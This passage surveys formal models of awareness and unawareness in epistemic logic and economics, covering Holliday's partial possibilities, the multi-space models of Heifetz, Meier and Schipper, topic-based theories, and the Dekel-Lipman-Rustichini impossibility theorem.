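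A better repair is to replace "sentence" with "representation" and to allow maps. But a map usually shows many things. The map-reader's map shows the whole coastline, so no map in her head expresses just the event that Sydney is on the coast. She could make a map that shows only this, but for the event that Sydney or Melbourne is on the coast, she would need several maps, one for each way the event could hold. The first premise then becomes that whoever knows an event has the resources to depict the ways it could hold, as opposed to the ways it could fail. Having these resources is Elliott's requirement for being aware of the event, so the premise is now the awareness-consistency principle. For knowers without language, the derivation therefore adds nothing to the direct case for the principle.

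### Possibilities that leave questions open

A state in a standard model settles every question, but a possibility in Holliday's model can leave some open. One possibility *refines* another if it settles every question the other settles, in the same way, and perhaps more. Set theorists have long used the same construction in a technique called forcing.

The barking dog gives a model with three possibilities:

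- *o* leaves open whether the dog barked.
- In *b*, the dog barked.
- In *s*, the dog was silent.

Both *b* and *s* refine *o*, and every possibility counts as a refinement of itself.

Not every set of possibilities is an event. An event has to satisfy two conditions:

- If it contains a possibility, it contains all the refinements of that possibility. Adding detail cannot make a settled event unsettled.
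- If every refinement of a possibility has a further refinement in the event, the event contains that possibility too. What will hold however the details turn out already holds.

Mathematicians call sets that satisfy both conditions *regular open* sets. The three possibilities have eight subsets, of which three, {*o*}, {*o*, *b*} and {*o*, *s*}, violate the first condition because they contain *o* without both of its refinements. The set {*b*, *s*} violates the second because it omits *o*, even though any way of filling in *o* leads to *b* or *s*. That leaves four events: ∅, {*b*}, {*s*} and Ω. A standard model with only the two complete states also has four events.

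"And" is still intersection, but "not" now gives the possibilities that have no refinement in the event, rather than the event's complement. So the negation of {*b*} is {*s*}, and *o* belongs to neither. "Or" gives the smallest event that contains both events. For {*b*} and {*s*} this is Ω, so "the dog barked or it did not" holds even at *o*, where neither half holds.

Some people may feel that this law should fail for someone who has never thought of the dog. Holliday mentions an approach by Evan Piermont that gives it up. Holliday keeps the law and attributes the feeling to confusing the sentence about the dog, which Watson is unaware of, with the event it expresses, which he is aware of.

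### What Watson is aware of

Holliday represents awareness with another correspondence, V, where V(ω) is the set of possibilities that the agent is aware of at ω. The agent is aware of an event if she can use it to divide any possibility she is aware of into the case where the event holds and the case where it does not. An investor may be aware of the possibility that a firm is profitable, which leaves open whether government agencies are investigating it. If she is aware of the event that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services are investigating the firm, she must also be aware of two more specific possibilities, one in which the firm is profitable and they are investigating it and one in which the firm is profitable and they are not.

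The exact definition uses *coarsest refinements*. A coarsest refinement of ν in E is a refinement of ν that belongs to E and adds no more detail than membership in E requires. An agent is aware of E at ω if, at ω and at all its refinements, whenever she is aware of a possibility ν, she is aware of every coarsest refinement of ν in E and every one in ¬E.

Suppose Watson is aware only of *o*, whichever possibility obtains, and Holmes is aware of all three possibilities. We only have to divide *o* to find out which events Watson is aware of.

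| Event | Coarsest refinement of *o* in the event | Coarsest refinement of *o* in its negation | Is Watson aware of the event? | Is Holmes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ω | *o* | none | yes | yes |
| {*b*} | *b* | *s* | no | yes |
| {*s*} | *s* | *b* | no | yes |
| ∅ | none | *o* | yes | yes |

Watson is aware of Ω because it does not divide *o*. In the notation for events, A(Ω) = Ω and A({*b*}) = ∅. If he knows exactly those events that his information entails and that he is aware of, he also knows Ω. As in the map-reader's case, every premise of the tautology argument holds except conjunct awareness, which fails because he is aware of ∅ but not of {*b*}.

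The partial possibility is essential. If every possibility were complete, none could be refined further. No event would then divide a possibility the agent was aware of, so by the definition she would be aware of every event.

The same definition gives the right results for the map-reader if we add three partial possibilities to her four states. One leaves everything open, one settles only that Sydney is on the coast, and one settles only that it is inland. There are now seven possibilities but still sixteen events. Suppose she is aware of the three partial possibilities but none of the complete ones. She is aware of the event that Sydney is on the coast, because it divides the fully open possibility into the other two partial ones.

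To divide the open possibility by the event that Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York, she would need a third case, in which Sydney is inland and there are kangaroos. This is state 3, which she is not aware of, so she is unaware of that event. Checking the other events in the same way shows that she is aware of only four of the sixteen: S, ¬S, Ω and ∅. Earlier these four were just a natural choice, but here they follow from the three possibilities she can think of. The theorist still has to specify those possibilities, but that is easier to justify than specifying a list of events.

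### The axioms and the representation theorem

Three laws of awareness hold in every model of this kind:

- **Symmetry**, A(E) = A(¬E). Dividing possibilities by E is the same as dividing them by ¬E.
- **Tautology**, A(Ω) = Ω. The trivial event divides nothing, so everyone is always aware of it.
- **Agglomeration**, A(E) ∩ A(F) ⊆ A(E ∩ F). Whoever is aware of two events is aware of their conjunction. Roughly, she can divide a possibility by E first and then divide the part where E holds by F.

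For knowledge and belief, the axioms include awareness-restricted monotonicity and a chain that runs from knowledge through belief to awareness:

K(E) ⊆ B(E) ⊆ A(E).

The awareness-consistency principle follows immediately.

An *algebra* of events is a collection of events with operations for "and", "or" and "not" that obey the usual logical laws. By Holliday's representation theorem, if any such algebra has operators for awareness, knowledge and belief that satisfy the axioms, then some partial-possibility model has matching events and operators. We can therefore begin with axioms, without saying what the states are or where knowledge comes from, and always find a model.

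This is easy to see for knowledge when there are finitely many states. At a given state, let I be the intersection of all the events the agent knows. Agents in these models know the conjunctions of what they know, so she knows I. If she is aware of an event that contains I, she knows that event by awareness-restricted monotonicity. Conversely, every event she knows contains I, and by the principle she is aware of every event she knows. So she knows exactly the events that contain I and that she is aware of, and we can treat I as her information. For example, when Sydney is on the coast, the map-reader knows S and Ω, so I is their intersection, S.

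The theorem shows that the axioms are consistent with unawareness and that no further laws follow from the way the models work. It does not show that the awareness-consistency principle is true of people, because the theorem assumes axioms that already imply the principle.

The theorem also covers cases that the partitional models of Fritz and Lederman cannot represent. One example is someone who is aware only of events that depend on finitely many tosses in an infinite series of coin tosses, such as heads on the third. In a partitional model whose states are complete infinite series, any two states differ on some toss, so some event she is aware of separates them, and every cell contains just one state. Every event is then a union of cells, so she is aware of every event, including those that depend on infinitely many tosses. Holliday's possibilities can instead be finite records of tosses,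 each of which can be refined by another toss, and none has to be complete. Because the usual logical laws still hold for events, Holliday can also use standard results from measure theory, the mathematical theory behind probability.

### Skirnobs from the planet Gzorp

If one sentence or thought that expresses an event is enough to make someone aware of it, awareness may be too easy to have. How easy it is depends on which sentences express the same event. On what Elliott calls the *metaphysical* conception of content, two sentences have the same content if it is metaphysically impossible for one to be true without the other. Water could not have been anything but H₂O, so "water is H₂O" has the same content as "H₂O is H₂O".

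Elliott imagines that Iggy meets an alien from the planet Gzorp, where a fruit called the skirnob grows. The alien says, in its own language, that Iggy is not aware of the proposition that skirnobs are poisonous. Iggy doesn't understand a word, but he knows that the alien has said something true.

But the alien may be wrong. Iggy can think, "The kind of fruit that the alien just mentioned is poisonous." If he uses the description only to fix which fruit he has in mind, his thought is true in exactly the possible worlds where skirnobs are poisonous. On the metaphysical conception, he has therefore entertained the proposition he is supposed to be unaware of.

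He could also leave out the alien and think of the kind of fruit that grows 65.24 light years away at a compass bearing of 92.45° and an elevation of 30.13°. Elliott suspects that some possible agents, but few if any actual people, lack the resources for such thoughts, and he calls the result a "practical triviality".

The map-reader can likewise think that the kind of animal on the left of Australia's coat of arms lives at Cape York. That animal is a kangaroo, so on the metaphysical conception she is aware of the event that there are kangaroos at Cape York, even if she has never seen the coat of arms. By symmetry and agglomeration, she is then aware of the event that Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York. This event follows from what she knows, so by awareness-restricted monotonicity she knows it.

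The awareness-consistency principle remains true, but it no longer explains anything about her. Knowing the disjunction turns out not to require the concept she lacks, so that lack cannot explain why she would fail to know it. The bridge principle does not help, because she understands the sentence about the coat of arms.

### What someone could know without evidence

Elliott replies by using an *epistemic* conception of content. Something is epistemically possible if nobody could rule it out a priori, that is, by reasoning alone. A state is now a complete way the world might be that nobody could rule out a priori, and two sentences express the same event if reasoning alone can show that they have the same truth value.

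For all Iggy can work out by reasoning alone, the alien was talking about some other fruit, which is poisonous, while skirnobs are harmless. So "the fruit the alien mentioned is poisonous" and "skirnobs are poisonous" hold in different states, and he can be aware of the first event and unaware of the second. The same goes for the fruit at a certain distance and bearing.

We can add a third yes-or-no question to the map-reader example, whether the animals on the left of the coat of arms live at Cape York. The model now has eight states and 256 events. If she can entertain only this question and the one about Sydney, she is aware of sixteen events. She knows one of them, that Sydney is on the coast or the coat-of-arms animals live at Cape York. The event that Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York is now a different set of states, and she is unaware of it.

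This conception distinguishes more of the events in these examples, but it still treats logically equivalent events as the same. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" and its counterpart about black holes both fail in every state, so the reply to the tautology argument is unaffected. According to one view, which Elliott finds in the work of Frank Jackson and David Chalmers, the epistemic and metaphysical conceptions use the same worlds, so the epistemic conception doesn't add impossible ones. It treats a world as a way things might actually be, for all we know a priori, while the metaphysical conception treats a world as a way things could have been, given how they actually are. On this view, events are sets of the same worlds either way, so neither conception is more fine-grained than the other.

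On the epistemic conception, it is harder to become aware of an event just by hearing a word. A person who has only heard of arthritis can use the word and be understood. But according to Elliott, she grasps something like "the disease that experts call 'arthritis'", and reasoning alone does not connect this with an expert's understanding. So if someone says "kangaroo" to the map-reader and explains nothing, she becomes aware of an event about whatever people call kangaroos, but not of the one a zoologist has in mind.

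This seems right for the map-reader. But if what a sentence expresses depends on what the speaker understands by it, a child and a zoologist may express different events with "there are kangaroos at Cape York". To ask whether the map-reader is aware of *the* event, we first have to say whose understanding of "kangaroo" we mean. An economist can settle this by deciding what the states in a model represent, but the model must then contain states in which the sentence is true on one understanding of the word and false on another. With only the original four states, the coat-of-arms thought and the kangaroo thought would be the same event again.

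Elliott does not require anyone to give up the metaphysical conception entirely. He says that most theorists who use the epistemic conception think each is useful for different purposes. The epistemic conception better describes what a person can reach by reasoning from her beliefs, because Iggy cannot get from the fruit the alien mentioned to skirnobs by any amount of reasoning.

### Is there anything special about unawareness?

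Some oddities remain on either conception, because every tautology still expresses Ω. The map-reader therefore knows and is aware of the event that there are kangaroos at Cape York or there are not. Elliott replies that this is "just an old problem dressed up in new clothes". Anyone who treats equivalent contents as identical is already committed to saying that a person who knows "*p* or not *p*" knows what every other tautology expresses. They have either found a way to accept that or given up the theory, and Elliott thinks unawareness gives them no new reason to do either.

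Stalnaker accepts this by saying that people can know Ω without knowing that a particular sentence expresses it. Holliday applies this to the sentence "every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium". The sentence is true in every state, so the economist of the 1960s knows the event it expresses. But she does not know that the sentence is true in every state, which is a fact about language.

We can test Elliott's claim by asking whether the reply works as well for unawareness as it does elsewhere. Suppose someone offers the economist a bet that costs one dollar and pays ten if the sentence about equilibria is true. She hesitates, although according to the theory she knows the event that the payment depends on. Stalnaker's explanation is natural here, because she doesn't know what "correlated equilibrium" means.

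Elliott illustrates the serious difficulty for coarse-grained content with the mathematicians who spent years trying to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. They understood every word of the hypothesis, so it is much stranger to say of them than of the economist that they didn't know which event the sentence expressed. If the theory can explain their behaviour, it can explain the economist's, so unawareness seems to be the easier case of the old problem.

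Unawareness might be harder to explain than the mathematicians' ignorance, because it affects ideal reasoners too. A theorist can attribute the mathematicians' ignorance to limited time and memory, and say that the theory describes ideal reasoners, but cannot set unawareness aside as a failure of reasoning. *Unawareness of Theorems*, for example, sets out to isolate the mistakes that come from unawareness alone, in agents who are otherwise rational. But Stalnaker's explanation of the bet does not depend on any failure of reasoning. A perfect logician who had never heard of a correlated equilibrium would also hesitate until someone defined the term.

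Elliott also asks whether awareness could create a separate problem for the predictions of a coarse-grained theory. People act to change what they think they can change. On this theory, anyone who believes a necessary truth also believes that it will hold whatever she does, so the belief gives her no reason to act. It is therefore hard to find an ordinary person whose behaviour shows that she lacks a belief in some necessary truth about her own awareness. The bet on a sentence does not show this, because it depends on what she believes about the sentence.

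Elliott's claim is therefore right about the objections that involve necessary truths and contradictions. It is also right about Gregory and the pipe, because that case depends on the equivalence of "the dog barked" with a longer sentence about the dog and the pipe. But unawareness itself is a problem for fine-grained theories too. On any theory, the event that Sydney is on the coast differs from the event that Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York, and the theory has to allow the map-reader to know the first without knowing the second.

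Elliott does not expect to convince anyone who already thinks that contents are finer than this. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether coarse-grained beliefs and desires can make sense of what people do. He takes the success of standard models of decision-making, which generally use coarse-grained contents, as a limited reason to think they can.

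## Second defence: events carry a subject matter

Many people feel that "there are kangaroos at Cape York or there are not" is about kangaroos, and that the map-reader therefore can't know what it expresses. Elliott and Holliday explain this feeling away as a confusion between sentences and events. The rival defence accepts the feeling and gives each event a subject matter in addition to the set of states in which it holds. Two sentences can then be true in the same states and still express different events. This blocks the argument from tautologies without giving up conjunct awareness.

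Heifetz, Meier and Schipper present the best-known model of this kind in *Interactive Unawareness* (2004). They wanted economists to be able to study unawareness as they already studied knowledge, using sets of states and no formal language. They also wanted the model to cover several people who reason about one another.

### A state space for each vocabulary

The model has several state spaces, each of which describes the world in its own vocabulary. Some vocabularies are richer than others, but for some pairs neither is richer, such as one that covers only Sydney and one that covers only kangaroos. The spaces form a *lattice*, which means that for any collection of spaces there is a poorest space at least as rich as all of them and a richest space no richer than any of them.

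A *projection* maps each richer space to each poorer one. It takes a state to what remains of its description after we drop the words that the poorer vocabulary lacks.

We build an event by choosing a set of states in one space and adding every state in any richer space that projects into that set. For example, adding that the wind was blowing doesn't change whether the dog barked. The event consists of all these states together with the space we started from, its *base-space*, which is the poorest space that can express it.

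The negation of an event consists of the remaining states of its base-space, extended in the same way. States in spaces that lack the vocabulary to express the event therefore belong neither to it nor to its negation. "And" is intersection, and the base-space of a conjunction is the poorest space that can express both conjuncts. "E or F" is the negation of "neither E nor F".

A possibility correspondence P again gives the states an agent considers possible. These all lie in a single space, which is no richer than the space of the state she is in, and one of them is the projection of that state. She knows E at ω when P(ω) ⊆ E, which is the usual rule. She is aware of E when the states she considers possible belong to a space that can express E. If Ω_E is the set of all states in such spaces, then

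K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E} and A(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ Ω_E}.

### Watson and the dog in two spaces

Suppose everyone takes for granted that a horse is missing, and the only open question is whether the dog barked. The poorer space has one state, *o*, whose description mentions the horse but not the dog. The richer space has two states: *b*, in which the dog barked, and *s*, in which it was silent. Both project to *o*.

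The richer space yields four events and the poorer one yields two. In fact the dog was silent. Holmes considers only *s* possible, while Watson, who has no thought of the dog, considers only *o* possible.

| Event | States in which it holds | Does Watson know it? | Is Watson aware of it? | Does Holmes know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The horse is missing or it is not | *o*, *b*, *s* | yes | yes | yes |
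| The horse is missing and it is not | none | no | yes | no |
| The dog barked | *b* | no | no | no |
| The dog was silent | *s* | no | no | yes |
| The dog barked or it did not | *b*, *s* | no | no | yes |
| The dog barked and it did not | none | no | no | no |

In Holliday's model of the same story, "the dog barked or it did not" holds even at *o*. In the present model it does not hold there, because the vocabulary available at *o* cannot express whether the dog barked.

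There are now two trivial events, one for each vocabulary. Watson knows the one about the horse, because {*o*} is a subset of {*o*, *b*, *s*}, but not the one about the dog, because {*o*} is not a subset of {*b*, *s*}. There are also two contradictions. Neither holds in any state, so they differ only in their base-spaces. Schipper thinks it natural to have several contradictions, since people can phrase them "with differing expressive powers".

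The awareness-consistency principle holds for every event. An event E contains only states that can express it, so E ⊆ Ω_E. If P(ω) ⊆ E, then P(ω) ⊆ Ω_E, which means that whoever knows E is aware of it.

Being aware of an event is the same as knowing the trivial event in its vocabulary, or A(E) = K(Ω_E). *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo 2009) uses the corresponding definition for sentences, in which someone is aware of a sentence if she knows that either the sentence or its negation is true. So knowing a tautology makes a person aware of everything it mentions, as the argument from tautologies assumed, but nobody knows a tautology that mentions something beyond her vocabulary.

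At *o*, Watson is neither aware nor unaware of the dog, because *o* can't express either claim. It represents the case as he sees it, and it doesn't occur to him to ask whether he has overlooked a dog.

This is useful when people reason about each other. In Schipper's version of the sale of a firm, shares are worth $100 each. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower that value by $20, and the buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither is aware of the other's possibility. The states the owner considers possible cover only the lawsuit, and in those states the buyer considers possible only a state that covers neither the lawsuit nor the innovation. The owner therefore knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. At $100, the buyer sees only a possible gain from buying, and the owner sees only a possible loss from keeping the shares. Heifetz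 and colleagues show that such trades are compatible with rationality and with strong assumptions about knowledge, although standard models rule out purely speculative trade.

### Back to the map-reader

We can model the map-reader by keeping states 1 to 4 as the richer space and adding a poorer one with two states, *coast* and *inland*. States 1 and 2 project to *coast*, and states 3 and 4 project to *inland*. The event S, that Sydney is on the coast, is now {*coast*, 1, 2}. The event that Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York needs the richer vocabulary, so it is still {1, 2, 3}.

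In state 1 she considers only *coast* possible, so she knows S. She does not know the disjunction, because *coast* is not in {1, 2, 3}. This is the correct result for the example that the standard model got wrong, and we still use the usual rule for knowledge.

Monotonicity also holds without restriction. The disjunction leaves out *coast*, so it is not a superset of S, and S no longer entails it in the model's sense. One event entails another only if the first event's vocabulary can express the second. Elliott and Holliday keep the ordinary notion of entailment and restrict which consequences people know, while Heifetz and colleagues restrict what counts as a consequence, but the map-reader makes the same inferences under both approaches.

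The two views do disagree about some sentences.

| Sentence | If events are sets of possibilities, she is | If events have a subject matter, she is |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney is on the coast or it is not. | aware of the event | aware of the event |
| Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York. | unaware of the event | unaware of the event |
| There are kangaroos at Cape York or there are not. | aware of the event | unaware of the event |
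| Sydney is on the coast, and either it is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York. | aware of the event | unaware of the event |

They disagree only when a sentence mentions kangaroos but its truth doesn't depend on them. Similarly, on the subject-matter view, "the dog barked, and it barked if Holmes is smoking" expresses a different event from "the dog barked". Inspector Gregory can therefore attend to the barking without attending to the conditional, and conjunct awareness still holds. The economist of the 1960s can also know that Ann and Bob will play a Nash equilibrium, because adding "and a correlated equilibrium" would change the event.

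### Li's product model

Li (2008), in *Information Structures with Unawareness*, builds similar events from a list of yes-or-no questions. A full state answers all of them. At each full state, the agent has awareness information, which is the set of questions she is aware of, and factual information, which is a set of full states. Her own state space contains only answers to the questions she is aware of.

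In Li's example, Charlie has spells when he hears nothing, but he is never aware of having a hearing problem. When his hearing works, he can tell whether it is raining. During a spell he can't, so his factual information leaves two full states possible, rain with the hearing problem and no rain with the hearing problem. He has the problem in both, so his information entails that he has it, and by the usual rule he would know it.

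Under Li's definition, an agent knows an event if she is aware of every question it involves and her factual information entails it. Charlie doesn't meet the first condition. From his point of view there are just two states, rain and no rain, and he can't tell which is actual. The awareness-consistency principle holds because awareness is one of the two conditions for knowledge, as it is in Fagin and Halpern's definition.

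For Li, "it rains" and "it rains, and there is a possibility that Charlie has a hearing problem" express essentially the same facts but are different events, because they require different awareness. Li suggests thinking of an event as a pair that consists of a state space and a set of states in it.

Li's model records factual information separately, so it can be used to predict what an agent learns when someone merely raises a question. If a friend asks Charlie during a spell whether he might have a hearing problem, he can work out that he does. In the two-space model of Watson, by contrast, Watson considers only *o* possible whether or not he was in a position to hear the dog, so we cannot tell from P what he would know if Holmes mentioned it. Belardinelli and Schipper add a second possibility correspondence for implicit knowledge, which can record the difference.

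### Truth conditions and topics

Holliday reads each event in models with several state spaces as a pair consisting of the event's truth conditions and its subject matter. The philosopher Stephen Yablo calls such pairs "directed propositions". Read this way, the models belong with a family of philosophical theories in which knowing something requires both having the right information and grasping what it is about.

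Kubyshkina and Petrolo use a theory of this kind to model ignorance. They take their notion of a topic from Peter Hawke, Aybüke Özgün and Franz Berto, who follow Yablo. Each atomic sentence has a topic, and the topic of a complex sentence is the *fusion* of the topics of its atomic sentences. Neither the order nor the repetition of topics affects their fusion. One topic is part of another if fusing the two gives the second.

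The model also specifies the total topic that the agent grasps. She is ignorant whether a sentence is true if its topic is not part of this total, or if she considers possible both worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false. So if she is not ignorant whether it is true, she grasps its topic, which is the awareness-consistency principle for knowing *whether*. The map-reader grasps the topic of Sydney's location but not the topic of kangaroos, so she is ignorant whether Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York, even though this is true in every world she considers possible.

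Topics distinguish fewer contents than sentences do. "It is cold and wet" has the same topic and truth conditions as "it is wet and cold", so nobody can be aware of one without the other, as they can in Fagin and Halpern's models. Two atomic sentences can also share a topic, as a sentence and its Hungarian translation presumably would. Logicians have also applied the approach to subjects other than knowledge and ignorance. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), for example, draws on the work of Hawke, Özgün and Berto to study intentions.

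But an event can have a topic without being finer than a set of states. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) describes another natural definition, on which the topic of a sentence is the smallest vocabulary needed to write a logically equivalent sentence. "Sydney is on the coast, and either it is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York" is equivalent to "Sydney is on the coast", so its topic is only Sydney. A tautology about kangaroos is equivalent to any other tautology, so it has no topic of its own.

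On this definition, logically equivalent sentences always have the same topic. If the map-reader is aware of everything whose topic she grasps, she is aware of exactly S, ¬S, Ω and ∅. These are the same four events as in the original model, so conjunct awareness fails again. The dispute is therefore over whether a sentence can be about something that makes no difference to its truth, rather than over whether events are about things.

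Topics also don't solve the problem of the coat of arms. If a topic consists of the things a thought is about, the map-reader's thought about the animal on the coat of arms is about kangaroos, so she grasps the topic after all. To avoid this, topics must depend on how she thinks of the animals. Elliott makes the same choice about truth conditions by using the epistemic conception of content.

### Awareness generated by atomic sentences

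A theorist who uses several state spaces has to say which events belong to which space. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2006), in *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness*, do this by building the states from sentences. They begin with a set of atomic sentences, and each subset is a vocabulary. A state is a complete and consistent description of the world in one of these vocabularies, including what each person knows. We project a state to a poorer space by deleting the sentences that use vocabulary the poorer space lacks.

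Three axioms govern awareness:

- A person is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of its negation.
- She is aware of a conjunction exactly when she is aware of both conjuncts.
- She is aware of "Holmes knows that *p*" exactly when she is aware of *p*, and likewise for anyone else in place of Holmes.

Every sentence in the language is built from atomic sentences using negation, conjunction and "knows that", so by applying these axioms repeatedly we can show that a person is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every atomic sentence in it. Computer scientists say that such awareness is *generated by primitive propositions*.

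Halpern and Rêgo point out that this makes the approach a special case of Fagin and Halpern's, with the added assumptions that atomic sentences generate awareness and that agents know what they are aware of.

Schipper calls the property "not completely innocent", because someone might be able to think about each atomic sentence separately but not about a very complicated sentence that combines them. This objection applies if awareness means processing a sentence, but not if it means having the concepts the sentence uses.

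The example of Gregory and the long tautology shows that the model captures little about processing. In the system of Heifetz and colleagues, anyone who is aware of a theorem knows it. Gregory is aware of "the dog did nothing in the night-time", so he knows every tautology built from that sentence, however long. Subject matter separates tautologies with different vocabularies, but equivalent sentences in the same vocabulary still express the same event. Subject matter can therefore explain why people miss something when they lack a concept, but not when a proof is hard.

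Elliott objects to the third axiom. "Jiggy is aware that *p*" contains no atomic sentence except *p*, so if awareness is generated by atomic sentences, Iggy is aware of what it expresses whenever he is aware of *p*. But Iggy may never have come across Jiggy and may have no way to represent him. He may also lack the concept of awareness.

This objection still applies if we use events instead of sentences, because the events that Holmes knows E and that he is aware of E have the same base-space as E. The same is true of Kubyshkina and Petrolo's topics, since "the agent is ignorant whether *p*" has the same topic as *p*. This is particularly awkward for a theory of subject matter, because "Holmes knows that the dog was silent" is surely about Holmes as well as the dog.

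The basic idea doesn't require this, though. A theorist could include Holmes and knowledge in the topic of "Holmes knows that the dog was silent", so that Watson could be aware of the dog without being aware of Holmes's state of mind. Positive introspection would then fail for agents with no concept of knowledge, such as the dog with its empty bowl, but the awareness-consistency principle would still hold.

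The simpler assumption suits the economists' purposes better. The buyers and sellers in their model know about each other and understand what knowledge is, so the model only needs to represent unawareness of things like lawsuits.

### Where the Boolean laws fail

In a Boolean algebra, "E, and either E or F" is always the same event as E. This law, called *absorption*, fails in models with several state spaces. For the map-reader, S is {*coast*, 1, 2} and the event that S or C holds is {1, 2, 3}. Their intersection is {1, 2}, which differs from S because it leaves out *coast*. Holliday explains that the longer event has the same truth conditions as E, but its subject matter also includes F.

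Contraposition, the rule that if E entails F then not-F entails not-E, also fails. The event {1}, that Sydney is on the coast and there are kangaroos at Cape York, entails S. The negation of S is {*inland*, 3, 4}, which is not a subset of {2, 3, 4}, the negation of {1}. So "Sydney is inland" does not entail "it is not the case that Sydney is on the coast and there are kangaroos at Cape York", because the conclusion requires a vocabulary that the premise lacks.

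So the events do not form a lattice under these operations for "and" and "or", although the spaces do, because a lattice must satisfy absorption. Many other laws still hold, such as that "E and F" is the same as "F and E" and that double negations cancel out. In general, a Boolean equation holds whenever the same events appear on both sides, since the two sides then have the same subject matter. Events with the same base-space form an ordinary Boolean algebra, so a theorist can assign probabilities within each space in the usual way.

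Defenders of the subject-matter view can reply that this is how the contents of thoughts behave. Adding "and either it is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York" to "Sydney is on the coast" brings up something new without ruling anything else out. A law that treats the two as identical holds for their truth conditions, but not for what a person needs in order to think them. All the Boolean laws return if we consider only truth conditions.

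This is a good reply if events are what people know and are aware of, but it is less convincing if events are what happens. Suppose two bookmakers offer the map-reader the same odds, one on "Sydney is on the coast" and the other on the longer sentence. The bets pay out in the same circumstances, so it would be odd to call them bets on different things happening. Yet she might accept the first and hesitate over the second. On the subject-matter view, she hesitates because she cannot entertain the event that the longer sentence expresses, whereas on Stalnaker's view she lacks only knowledge about the sentence, as with the economist's bet.

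## Knowing that one does not know: the theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

The argument from tautologies assumes conjunct awareness, which anyone who treats events as sets of possibilities can reject. Dekel and colleagues' 1998 theorem reaches the same conclusion without that assumption. Its premises concern what people can know about their own ignorance and unawareness. One premise, Plausibility, contains the awareness-consistency principle, so the theorem might look like a reason to doubt the principle.

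### The axioms

Besides necessitation, the theorem has three premises. Each must hold for every event E at every state.

- **Plausibility**, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent who is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it.
- **AU Introspection**, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- **KU Introspection**, K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a particular event.

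Plausibility consists of two separate claims. The first, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E), is the awareness-consistency principle stated in terms of unawareness. The second, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(E)), means that anyone who knows that she does not know an event is aware of that event.

Elliott traces the second half and AU Introspection to the same intuition. Anyone who can think that one thing does not stand in some relation to another must be able to think of both. If the map-reader can think "I do not know that there are kangaroos at Cape York" or "I am unaware that there are kangaroos at Cape York", she can think about kangaroos.

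Dekel and colleagues defend KU Introspection by considering two cases. If the agent is aware of E, it is false that she is unaware of it, and nobody can know a falsehood. If she is unaware of E, her unawareness should prevent her from knowing that she is unaware of it.

The axiom still allows her to know that there is *something* she is unaware of. In Elliott's example, Iggy uses the name "Silly" for the proposition that the shortest English sentence expresses, out of all the propositions he is unaware of. He can work out that he is unaware of Silly, if there is such a proposition. But he has no idea which proposition it is, so there is no particular event E for which he knows U(E).

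### The proof

The theorem's main part has a four-line proof.

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). (AU Introspection)
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))). (The second half of Plausibility, applied to the event U(E))
3. ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω). (By KU Introspection, K(U(E)) is ∅, so its negation is Ω)
4. ¬K(Ω) = ∅. (Necessitation)

So U(E) is empty, whatever E is, and the agent is never unaware of anything.

Suppose the map-reader is unaware of the event that there are kangaroos at Cape York. By the first line, she is unaware of her unawareness. By the second, she does not know that she does not know of her unawareness. By KU Introspection, she does not know of her unawareness in any state, so "she does not know of her unawareness" is true in every state and expresses the trivial event. She therefore does not know the trivial event, which contradicts necessitation.

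Giving up necessitation but keeping monotonicity helps little. The first three lines still show that an agent who is unaware of even one event does not know Ω. Since every event entails Ω, monotonicity implies that she would know Ω if she knew any event, so she knows no event.

As Holliday points out, the proof uses only the second half of Plausibility. It does not use the awareness-consistency principle, so rejecting the principle does not block the proof as it stands.

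The original four-state model of the map-reader, with knowledge defined as information plus awareness, satisfies the principle and necessitation but violates the other conditions. She is unaware of C in every state, so U(C) = Ω. She is aware of Ω, which violates AU Introspection, and she knows Ω, which violates KU Introspection. She never knows C, so ¬K(C) is also Ω, and she knows that too, contrary to the second half of Plausibility. These violations arise partly because the model has no state in which she has learned what a kangaroo is, so her unawareness is the same event as a tautology. A fairer test needs a model in which her awareness varies.

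### Where the awareness-consistency principle does some work

Fritz and Lederman note that if knowledge is factive, KU Introspection follows from other axioms. The awareness-consistency principle is one of these axioms. Suppose that at some state an agent knows that she is unaware of E.

1. She is unaware of E. (Factivity)
2. So she is unaware of being unaware of E. (AU Introspection)
3. So she does not know that she is unaware of E. (The awareness-consistency principle)

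This contradicts the supposition, so K(U(E)) = ∅. We can therefore replace KU Introspection in the theorem with factivity and the principle. Someone who rejects the principle can also reject KU Introspection, which leaves room for unawareness.

A model with three states shows this. Let P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}, with the usual rule for knowledge. At *a* and *c* the agent is unaware of {a} and of {a, c}, and she is aware of everything else. Factivity, necessitation, AU Introspection and the second half of Plausibility all hold at every state. At *a*, however, she knows {a} without being aware of it, and she also knows that she is unaware of it. (The model violates symmetry, which the 1998 theorem does not assume.)

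That combination makes some sense if being unaware means not paying attention, but none if it means lacking the concepts. A person absorbed in a film can know, without thinking about it, that she is not attending to the number of stars in the universe.

Dekel and colleagues report in a footnote that the economist Tim van Zandt found another way to derive KU Introspection, using monotonicity in place of AU Introspection. Suppose someone knows that she is unaware of E. By the principle, being unaware of E entails not knowing E, so by monotonicity she knows that she does not know E. By the second half of Plausibility, being unaware of E also entails *not* knowing that one does not know E. By monotonicity she knows that this is true of her too, so by factivity it is true, which contradicts the previous result. Plausibility therefore guarantees KU Introspection in any model with a possibility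 correspondence and factive knowledge, and Dekel and colleagues conclude that the main conflict is between such models and AU Introspection.

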